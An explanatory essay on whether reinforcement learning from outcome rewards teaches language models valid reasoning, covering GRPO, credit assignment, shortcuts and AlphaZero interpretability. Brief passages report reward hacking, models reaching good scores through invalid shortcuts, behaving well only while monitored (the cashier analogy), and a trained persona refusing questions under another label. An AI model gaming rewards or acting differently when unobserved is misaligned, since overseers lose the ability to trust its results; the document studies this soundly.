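# Can reward alone teach an agent the right steps?

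## What it means to learn the right steps from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without the agent needing to be shown how to do the task. The agent tries something, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Often the score depends only on the result, so the agent can score well with steps that no teacher would accept.

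For example, a pupil might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the step is wrong. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. A teacher who marks only answers will still give full marks for 16/64, and the pupil will probably strike out digits again.

Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft (2011), in *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades*, asked 202 educators and scientists to mark the struck-out sixes on a scale from 0 to 5. The graders disagreed widely, with 32% giving full credit, more than 20% giving none, and the rest spread almost evenly in between. The generous graders often commented that the answer was correct and that this was enough. Most of the disagreement went away once the graders saw two more answers from the same imaginary pupil, who had turned 25/75 into 2/7 and 13/39 into 1/9. About 86% then gave a third of the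 marks or less.

But more questions help only if the wrong method fails on some of them. Weisstein's MathWorld entry *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators on which digit-striking works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The wrong method would get a perfect score on a test made up of those four. However, it fails on 320 of the 324 proper fractions of the same form (the numerator's second digit is the denominator's first, no digit is zero, and the numerator's two digits differ). A method that gives the right answer on the training cases but not in general is a *shortcut*.

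### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do or write next. The pupil's policy is "strike out matching digits". In a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, the policy is the network itself. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, treat it as something that takes a problem and the steps so far and returns the next step. The steps a model writes before its answer are its *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, and correspond to the working on a pupil's sheet.

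The *base model* is the language model before the reward training under discussion. Often it has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of text. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on reward training, gives the example of asking one for the capital of France and getting back a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. In other experiments, the base model already follows instructions.

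*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further to imitate written examples. For fractions, the examples would be worked solutions. Imitation has its own version of the digit-striking problem, as Verma found with a model trained to use a search engine. In the training examples, people searched, found the results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. The model's output came to look just like the examples, but when given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

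An *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the final answer or result. A *process reward* is a score for the individual steps. The pupil with 16/64 would get full marks from an outcome reward, but a process reward would mark the striking-out as wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) compares the two. An outcome reward is as dependable as its checker, but it comes only once per attempt and doesn't show which steps helped. Working out which earlier steps deserve praise or blame for a result is the problem of *credit assignment*. A process reward comes more often, but it comes from a second model that has learned to judge steps. That model can be biased, or the policy can learn to exploit it.

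*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts, rewarding those whose answers an automatic check finds correct. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model lists eight primes and adds them up. A short program then compares the final number with 77 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because the program ignores everything above the last line, a response that left out 2 and 13 but counted 15 as a prime would also total 77 and earn the same reward. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on inputs with known outputs.

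*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that recent RLVR studies almost exclusively reward the final answer. This practice makes *reward hacking* possible, where an agent obtains the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Verma describes a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves 30 out of 100 problems with one try at each, and 70 with 64 tries at each, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@64 is 70%. Pass@1 describes how reliable the model is. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k with large k to estimate what a model can solve at all.

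### Four things that "it has learned the steps" can mean

In the least demanding sense, an agent has learned the right steps if its answers are correct. The pupil who struck out the sixes in 16/64 meets that standard on this problem, even though the working is invalid. A *valid step* is one that follows from what precedes it, whether or not the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues measure the gap between correct answers and valid steps with the trace error rate, the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one written step is wrong. They single out these cases because an answer key can be used to reject solutions that end in a wrong answer, but not bad solutions that end in a right one.

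Valid working can have no effect on the answer. Suppose a second pupil copies 1/4 from a neighbour's sheet and, knowing that the teacher likes to see working, writes "divide top and bottom by 16" above it. The step is valid, but the pupil would still hand in 1/4 if the line were erased or the 16 were changed to an 18. A *used step* is one that helps to cause the answer, so changing or removing it can change the answer.

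Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, make nearly the same distinction for language models. A chain of reasoning may be easy for an outsider to check yet have no causal link to the answer, or the answer may depend heavily on reasoning too vague for anyone to check. Checkable reasoning is not always valid, since an outsider may recover the answer from reasoning that skips or garbles a step. To find out whether a model uses its reasoning, Yu and colleagues cut the chain off partway and make the model answer early. If the final answer is already as likely after the first few words as after the whole chain, the rest of the chain had no effect on the answer. The pupil who strikes out digits does better on causal importance than the one who copies, because striking out digits, though a bad step, did produce the answer.

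A third pupil knows only that you may halve the top and bottom of a fraction together. The pupil reduces 16/64 to 8/32, then 4/16, 2/8 and 1/4. These steps are valid, and the pupil uses them to reach the answer. But the same pupil gets stuck at 3/6 when simplifying 12/24, and cannot start on 13/39. So steps can be valid, and the pupil can rely on them, yet they may not extend to cases unlike the training cases. A worksheet on which every denominator was a power of two would not have revealed this.

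An ability can be learned to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how far it extends to new cases. A problem with larger numbers is one kind of new case, and a task that requires two known operations in an unfamiliar order is another, probably harder kind. Researchers who study such combinations use the term *atomic skills* for the single operations that a task requires and that a learner can pick up separately, such as finding a common factor or dividing.

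The four meanings do not quite build on one another. A pupil who works in the head may get every fraction right, including unfamiliar ones, without writing anything down. The pupil's ability extends to new problems, but there are no written steps that could be valid or used. Evidence about one of the four is at best indirect evidence about the others.

### The right thing and the right reason

Reward can also apply to conduct, where the parallel distinction is between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reason. Suppose two cashiers always give correct change, one because the money belongs to the customer and the other because the manager counts the till every evening. The change corresponds to the pupil's answer, the reason a cashier would give if asked corresponds to the written steps, and the cashier's actual motive corresponds to the steps the pupil used. Whether the pupil's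 ability extends corresponds to whether the cashier would still give correct change on an evening when the manager is away.

The parallel is imperfect. Uesato and colleagues hope that reasoning people can follow may help expose systems that reach attractive results by deceptive or unethical means, such as subtly manipulating people to raise a metric. That resembles the struck-out sixes, because the result looks fine but someone who examined the steps would find a bad one. The frightened cashier is a harder case. As long as the manager keeps counting, there is no bad step to find, because every action is exactly what the honest cashier would have done.

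### Two opposed answers

One view is that reward for results alone can teach the right steps, because enough reward over varied enough tasks forces real competence. (In the boldest version, reward is enough to produce intelligence in general.) The argument starts from the fact that shortcuts work only in some cases. Digit-striking gives the right answer for four fractions and the wrong answer for 320, so a pupil who is tested on all of them and gets marks only for right answers will earn very few by using it. On this view, fewer methods keep earning reward as the tasks become more varied, and the method that earns it on every task is the correct one.

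In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a more exact argument, which holds even if the shortcut sometimes gives the right answer. They assume that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, and they think pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model enough sense of logic to make this true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's attempts contain correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and incorrect reasoning 30% of the time. Of 100 attempts, 60 then earn the reward, and 45 of those contain correct reasoning. So 75% of the reinforced attempts contain correct reasoning, compared with 50% of all attempts, even though nobody checked the reasoning. The effect depends on the difference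 between the two success rates. On a test made up of Weisstein's four fractions, both methods always give the right answer, so reward would not increase the share of correct reasoning.

People on this side can also cite Lambert, who reports that the gains from RLVR carry over to questions the model has never seen and to some new domains. Verma argues that because the model generates its own attempts, it can find by chance a strategy that appears in no demonstration, such as a more precise search query, and the reward will then reinforce it.

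The opposing view is that reward only selects among behaviours the learner already has, because it cannot strengthen an attempt that never occurs. Yue and colleagues defend a version of this view for current RLVR, arguing that the base model could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths. Their main evidence is that the trained models score higher on pass@k when k is small, but the base models overtake them as k rises into the tens or hundreds. Wen and colleagues object that pass@k also counts lucky answers that follow bad reasoning, and they prefer a stricter measure that requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct.

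Selection in this sense describes where a method came from, and it can still be very useful. A method that a model finds once in fifty attempts is of little use to someone who asks once, but training may make the model use it nearly every time.

The selection view goes further when applied to reasons. The honest cashier and the frightened one hand over the same change and balance the same till, so a reward that depends on the till cannot favour one motive over the other. It leaves the cashier's original motive unchanged. A defender of the first answer would reply that different reasons lead to different conduct in some situations, and that sufficiently varied training would include those situations. But somebody has to think of them and be able to tell good conduct from bad in them.

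Some practitioners accept part of each answer. Verma holds that reward can take a model past the demonstrations it learned from, but that the base model's ceiling is much harder to exceed. In Verma's runs, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. Both camps agree that reward strengthens things the learner happened to try. They disagree about what a learner can come to try after many rounds of this, and about how often sound and unsound methods give different results on the training cases.

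## How a reward for the answer changes the steps before it

An outcome reward comes after the last step of an attempt, but training on it changes how likely the model is to write each earlier step. The change builds up over many small updates.

### One training update

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It picks each token at random, based on the probability it gives every possible next token, so the same question can lead to different attempts. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at reducing 16/64 to lowest terms. Two end in 1/4. The other six stop too early, for example at 8/32, or make an arithmetic mistake. A checker gives the two attempts that end in 1/4 a reward of 1 and the others 0.

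Training then has to turn these rewards into pushes up or down. A common way of doing this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If an attempt's reward is r, its *advantage* is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Earlier methods usually trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average for this, which makes training much cheaper.

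| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no update |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | no update | – |

When all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt gets pushed up or down. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that filters out such groups. Lambert points out that nearly unanimous groups have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. A single success among eight attempts gets a bigger push than each success would get if there were two.

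The advantages then have to change the network. Write π(y | q) for the probability that the model answers question q with attempt y. The model's average reward on q is the sum of π(y | q) × r(y) over all possible attempts. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises a quantity fastest. Because ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, the gradient of the average reward is

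∇(average reward) = average over attempts of r(y) × ∇ log π(y | q)

This is the *policy gradient* in its simplest form. The factor ∇ log π(y | q) is the change in the weights that makes attempt y more probable, and the reward scales that change. Training can estimate the right-hand side from the model's own attempts, without any information about how the checker works. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) credits the general theorem to Sutton and colleagues (2000), and lists Williams's REINFORCE (1992) among the methods that rely on it.

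GRPO puts the advantage in place of the raw reward:

change in weights = η × average over the group of A × ∇ log π(y | q)

Here η is the step size. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also limits how far an update can move a token's probability and still improve the objective, and it penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

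### Every step gets the same credit

The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | q) = sum over tokens of log π(token | q, earlier tokens)

Multiplying the sum by the advantage A multiplies every term by the same A. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes explicitly that the advantage is constant across all the tokens of a response.

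Suppose one of the two correct attempts divided top and bottom by 16, and the other struck out the sixes. Every token in both attempts gets +1.73, including those that strike out the sixes. Every token in an attempt that reduced 16/64 to 8/32 and then made a mistake gets −0.58, so the update makes that valid step less likely too.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, complained about rewarding models for the final answer in an interview with the podcaster Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). If three of a model's hundred attempts at a problem reach the right answer, training raises the probability of everything in those three, including any wrong approaches the model tried before finding the solution. Karpathy called the method "terrible" but said everything before it was much worse.

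Tokens that receive equal credit can still change by different amounts. A network gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that an update moves the chosen token's score by η × (1 − P) × A, where η is the learning rate, P is the token's probability before the update, and A is the credit it receives. A token the model would have picked 20% of the time moves by 0.80 × ηA, which is 16 times as much as the 0.05 × ηA for one it would have picked 95% of the time. Updates therefore change unusual steps much more than routine ones. This helps when the unusual step is an insight, but it reinforces an unusual mistake just as strongly when the attempt happens to reach the right answer anyway.

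*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the credit to tokens that influence the final answer. It estimates that influence either by altering tokens and measuring the effect on the answer, or by an approximation that needs less computation. Both versions clearly beat ordinary GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. In the terms of the previous section, this directs credit towards *used* steps, which may or may not be *valid*. Striking out the sixes produced the 1/4, so that step would presumably get more credit than under ordinary GRPO.

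### What averaging repairs

A single update doesn't reliably distinguish good steps from bad ones, but training runs over many problems, and whether a step becomes more or less likely depends on all the attempts in which it occurs. Suppose a wrong turn occurs in 300 of 1,000 attempts. The model can recover from it, so 40% of those attempts still succeed, compared with 60% of the other 700. The overall success rate is then 54%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, each of the 120 successes that contain the wrong turn pushes it up by 0.46, and each of the 180 failures pushes it down by 0.54. The total is 55.2 − 97.2 = −42, so training discourages the wrong turn on balance, even though it rewarded it 120 times.

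This repair works because the wrong turn makes the model less likely to answer correctly. If attempts with and without it succeeded equally often, the pushes toward and away from it would cancel out on average, and only chance would decide whether the step became more common. This happens with any remark, true or false, that the model writes down and then ignores. Chance can still make such remarks more common, much as B. F. Skinner's pigeons came to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.

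For the favourable case, Wen and colleagues prove their argument from the previous section as a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same chance for incorrect reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for attempts with correct reasoning

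−p(α − β)/σ for attempts with incorrect reasoning

If α is greater than β and the rewards are not all the same, the first expression is positive and the second is negative, so updates make correct reasoning more common on average. In the ideal case, where correct reasoning always succeeds and incorrect reasoning never does, the first expression becomes √((1 − p)/p), which is +1.73 when p is 25%, as in the worked example. Wen and colleagues accept that real models fall short of this ideal, and say that developers often have to fine-tune a model towards proper reasoning before reward training starts.

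Whether α is greater than β depends on the training problems as well as the model, because β is the rate at which bad reasoning still reaches the correct answer on those problems.

### Two methods in competition

Suppose a language model reduces fractions in one of two ways. In 20% of attempts it uses a valid method, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise fails because of arithmetic errors. In the other 80% it strikes out matching digits. This succeeds 50% of the time, because it works on Weisstein's four fractions, which make up half of the training examples, and fails on the rest.

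The log-odds of the valid method are the natural logarithm of its share divided by the other method's share. They start at ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39. Let each update add

η × (success rate of the valid method − success rate of striking)

With η = 1, each update adds 0.4. Over four updates, the valid method's share rises from 20% to 27%, 36%, 45% and 55%.

Changing only the training fractions gives very different results:

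| Training fractions | Success rate of striking | Valid method's share after 4 updates | Overall success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 324, equally often | 1% | 90% | 19% → 81% |
| Half from the four lucky ones | 50% | 55% | 58% → 72% |
| Only the four lucky ones | 100% | 14% | 98.0% → 98.6% |

In the last row, the valid method is used less because striking always gives the right answer on those fractions, while the valid method fails one time in ten. The training score still goes up. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO raises a model's probability of success above that of the reference model. The last row is consistent with that kind of guarantee, which covers how often the model succeeds but not which method it uses.

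Adding to the log-odds is the *multiplicative* form of the update because it is equivalent to multiplying each method's share by exp(η × its success rate) and then rescaling the shares to sum to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that a variant called the natural policy gradient takes exactly this form when the policy has a separate adjustable score for each option. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the same update to the replicator equation, which describes how the fitter types in a population crowd out the others. Here, a method's fitness is its success rate.

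The ordinary policy gradient moves in the same direction but is slower when a method is rare. For two methods, it adds only 2 × share × (1 − share) times as much to the log-odds, so the valid method would reach about 31% after four updates instead of 55%. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the ordinary version can take exponentially long, or even longer; the intuitive reason it gives is that the best option can start with a probability too close to zero. The table's percentages are therefore a better guide to which method wins than to how quickly it wins.

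Reward favours the valid method only if the model tries it, the method earns reward more often than the alternatives, and the training problems include some where the shortcut gives a different answer.

Multiplying a method's share of attempts cannot raise it above zero if it starts at zero. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) states this as a property of the update, which preserves the set of options with nonzero probability. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but a small enough probability has nearly the same effect. In the two-method model, a valid method that starts at one in a million attempts needs only about 35 updates to reach half of all attempts, provided each update uses exact success rates. But a real model making eight attempts per question would produce the method about once in 125,000 questions, and until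 then there would be no attempt using that method to reward.

The two-method model is probably too pessimistic in treating each method as indivisible. A network reuses its weights across problems, so rewarding a step in one problem can make that step more likely in others, and may lead the network to try a combination of steps it never tried before. Experiments can test this by controlling which skills a network starts with.

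Rewarding the answer favours the method that succeeds more often, which may not be the valid one. If a model gets each step of a valid ten-step method right 99% of the time, the whole method succeeds only about 90% of the time. A one-step shortcut that works on 95% of the training problems would earn more reward.

With the numbers above, training makes the agent use the valid method more often if striking fails on more than one in ten training fractions, and less often if it fails on fewer.

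Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that behaves much like the two-method model. They fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers correctly when the question has label A and refuses when it has label B, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, but only on questions with label A. The model ended up answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B.

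The questions were identical under the two labels, so the second group was no harder. Training had selected a persona that did well under the rewarded label and refused everywhere else. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately made the set-up artificial, and it can't show how often anything similar happens in ordinary training. But it does show that a model's training score can rise while the model fails completely on the same questions under another label.

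They also prove that when several methods tie for the highest success rate and a worse method is still in use, the ordinary policy gradient increases the lead of the tied method that started out more common. So on the four lucky fractions, even a valid method that never made a mistake would fall further behind striking, because striking was more common at the start.

### How much a yes or no can teach

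A reward also gives the learner only limited information. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, imagined a "child-machine" in which a reward signal makes the events that led to it more likely to happen again, which is close to what a policy-gradient update does. But he thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied".

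Turing imagined a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text and being hit for every wrong guess, which would leave the child very sore. Turing concluded that the teacher needs other, "unemotional" channels of communication. For example, giving orders in a symbolic language would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

Information theory gives an exact version of the limit. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in learning whether it succeeded is the entropy

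H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A right-or-wrong verdict conveys 1 bit on average when the success rate is 50%, about 0.81 bits at 25%, and about 0.08 bits at either 1% or 99%, where the learner could usually have predicted it. Showing the right answer to a learner who would have given it 1% of the time conveys about 6.6 bits, roughly 80 times as much as the verdict at that success rate. GRPO's groups have the same problem. At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt and so produce no update.

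The argument reappeared in 2025 in *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman wrote for Thinking Machines. LoRA trains a large network by leaving its weights fixed and adjusting a much smaller set of added numbers. Schulman wanted to know how small that set could be. In a policy-gradient update, the factor ∇ log π comes from the model's own attempt, and only the advantage depends on the reward. So an attempt can't convey more information about the reward than the advantage contains. For a yes/no reward, this is about one bit, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens.

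One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest LoRA for the model had about 3 million adjustable numbers, which should have been more than enough to store that information, and it matched the results of training the whole network. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, supplied about 5.3 million bits.

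Schulman presents the figure as an upper bound and says it may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An agent that also learned to predict its observations could learn more from each attempt. A model that never earns a reward learns nothing, because its advantage never varies.

Karpathy made the same point to Patel less formally, describing the process as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work for a minute and get back a single number, which training then spreads over everything it did. A person who had solved the problem would review the solution and work out which parts had gone well. But like Verma, Karpathy thought reward can lead to solutions that imitation would miss.

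The usual reply is that a few bits are enough if the learner only has to choose among methods it already has. Picking one method out of a million takes about 20 bits. Thinking Machines similarly describes the information as identifying which reward function, or which class of best policy, the learner faces from a discrete set. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from Morris and colleagues that RLVR may work less by adding substantial new knowledge than by activating or rearranging capabilities the base model already has. On this view, pretraining on text serves as Turing's unemotional channel. If the model can already produce "Casabianca" from its training text, reward only has to make it recite the poem when asked.

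This reply explains how reward training can achieve so much with so little information, but it relies heavily on what the learner brings to training. The information must also help distinguish the right method from the wrong one. A model that simplifies 16/64 correctly a hundred times could be dividing out the common factor or just striking out the sixes, since both give 1/4. One correct answer to 12/24 rules out digit-striking, because striking out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

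## Agents that start with nothing but reward

A language model learns so much in pretraining that its later successes can't show what reward does by itself. Agents whose networks start with random weights are a better test, because they act at random at first and have no demonstrations to imitate. Most of the evidence about them comes from games, where some have become far stronger than any human player.

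### The argument that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that only tries to reduce its hunger still needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and enough social intelligence to mislead thieves. None of these abilities needs its own reward. Even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. In a rich enough environment, the choice of reward therefore matters less than one might expect.

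The argument has two premises. First, the environment must demand an ability, meaning that an agent without it would earn less reward. Second, learning must keep raising the agent's reward until the agent has every ability that the environment repeatedly demands. Silver and colleagues don't promise that this will happen quickly, and they accept that someone could construct artificial environments in which learning fails. How much an environment demands is a separate question. For example, a worksheet of Weisstein's four fractions demands no knowledge of common factors.

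Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to treating reward as a single number. Suppose a self-driving car can take three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. If the designer takes a weighted average of the two scores, the car will never choose the compromise, because one of the extreme routes always averages at least 5. Rewarding the car for the lower of the two scores would make it choose the compromise, and that reward is still a single number. But Vamplew and colleagues pointed out that some priorities can't be expressed as a single number, such as a strict ranking in which no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety.

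They agree with Silver and colleagues that a single number is enough for acquiring knowledge and for imitation. They doubt that it is enough for new tasks, because an agent that has only ever observed one reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes. They also worry that an agent could learn unacceptable conduct from reward. For example, an agent that trades a household's solar power could learn to submit bluff bids if these saved money, even though the household would not accept them.

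Other researchers have asked whether rewards can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats this as a separate, older question and works out the conditions under which they can. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a reward that depends only on the present situation and action cannot express some tasks. "Always turn the same way, whichever way you choose" is one such task, because whether a left turn is acceptable depends on the earlier turns. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single number can't represent goals that aren't comparable with one another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* ends by asking whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition, "not just behavior".

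Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues support it mainly by observing that known solutions are consistent with it. This complaint is hard to dismiss because a defender can always explain a missing ability by saying that the agent's environment never demanded it. To test the hypothesis, someone has to specify what an environment demands, then look inside the agent or put it in a new situation.

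### Why self-play makes reward informative

The main example in *Reward is enough* is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its reward is 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. By the count in the previous section, this reward gives about one bit of information per game.

In self-play, the result of a game usually provides close to a full bit of information. Every game ends in a result that follows from the rules, so even random play produces some wins and losses to learn from. The opponent is also always about as strong as the learner, so the learner wins about half of its games, leaving aside draws, and results are most informative when wins and losses are equally likely. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose nearly every game, and one who practised against a single weak opponent would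 soon win every game, so either would learn very little from the results.

Self-play also makes many shortcuts stop working. Suppose the program finds a trap that beats careless opponents. Its opponent is the same network, so the program soon falls into the trap itself, loses, and learns to avoid it. The trap then stops earning reward. A fixed set of problems doesn't adapt in this way, so a shortcut that works on it can keep earning reward.

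Besides reward, AlphaZero has the rules and a search that tries out possible continuations before each move in training. Its network learns to predict the result of the game and to choose the moves that the search ranked highest. Each position therefore has its own training target, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The search contains no human chess strategy, since it relies on the network's predictions of who will win, but it makes credit assignment much easier than using the final result alone.

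### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its network might have won by methods unlike those of human chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested this with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple formula, based on a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, fitted to predict a feature of the input. If it predicts king safety much better from those numbers than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something close to it. The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for evaluating positions, and added 116 of their own. As a further control, they fitted probes to random numbers.

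The probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, and these appeared in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. After about 16,000 of the million training steps, the value of the pieces on the board began to predict how AlphaZero judged a position. King safety, threats and piece mobility began to matter at around 32,000 steps. Standard opening moves appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least one move ahead even without its search. The probes failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns, though this may be partly because the probes were simple.

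Before he saw these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated the pieces more accurately, and that the version at 64,000 steps mainly improved on king safety.

Agents trained on the same reward can still learn to prefer different moves. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of the networks preferred one reply about 90% of the time, and the other two preferred a different reply more than 85% of the time. Chess theory rates the two replies about equally. This fits the earlier point that reward alone does not determine which method an agent learns when several succeed equally often.

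A probe only shows that information is present, and McGrath and colleagues say that their results establish correlation, not causation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues went further in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They amplified concepts inside AlphaZero's network, and this changed the moves it chose, which shows that the network uses those concepts.

Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human experts lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters attempted a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Four people is a very small sample, and practice may explain part of the improvement, but memorised positions would not have helped with the new puzzles. The peer-reviewed journal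 *PNAS* published the study in 2025.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

AlphaZero's designers gave it a search procedure. A harder question is whether reward can teach an agent to plan without built-in planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no component built to predict the effects of its actions, but it has a memory and processes each position three times before moving.

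Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would track two facts about every square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each fact can be one of the four directions or "never". Because these facts are about the future, an observer can only fill them in after watching the whole game.

Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict both facts from the agent's memory. For each square, a probe read only the 32 numbers stored for that square. The probes did far better than similar probes that read the board directly, including on levels from a separate set. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some had gaps.

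The arrows also changed as the agent processed a position. In one example, the agent planned an obvious route, found that it was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. It extended several paths at once, working forward from boxes and backward from targets. Planning algorithms in reinforcement learning don't usually work this way.

Bush and colleagues altered the stored plans to test whether the arrows guided the agent's moves or were a by-product while some other process chose the moves. The agent then formed and carried out the plans they wanted, which altering a by-product could not have caused. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra time to think before moving. This is strong evidence that reward can produce sensible steps that the agent uses, though it comes from one kind of network and one kind of puzzle.

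### What varied goals require of an agent

Such internal knowledge may sometimes be unavoidable. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals over several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem applies to agents that take a goal as an input, in environments where they can see everything relevant and the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also requires a limit on the agent's *regret*, the gap between its performance and the best possible.

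The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose a door opens on an unknown share of pushes, and a robot may choose as its goal either that the door opens on at most six of the next ten pushes or that it opens on more than six. A competent robot will pick the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice roughly reveals whether the door opens more than 60% of the time. Repeating the question with other thresholds narrows the estimate. The limit on regret rules out bad choices, because they would make the robot fall short of the best possible performance.

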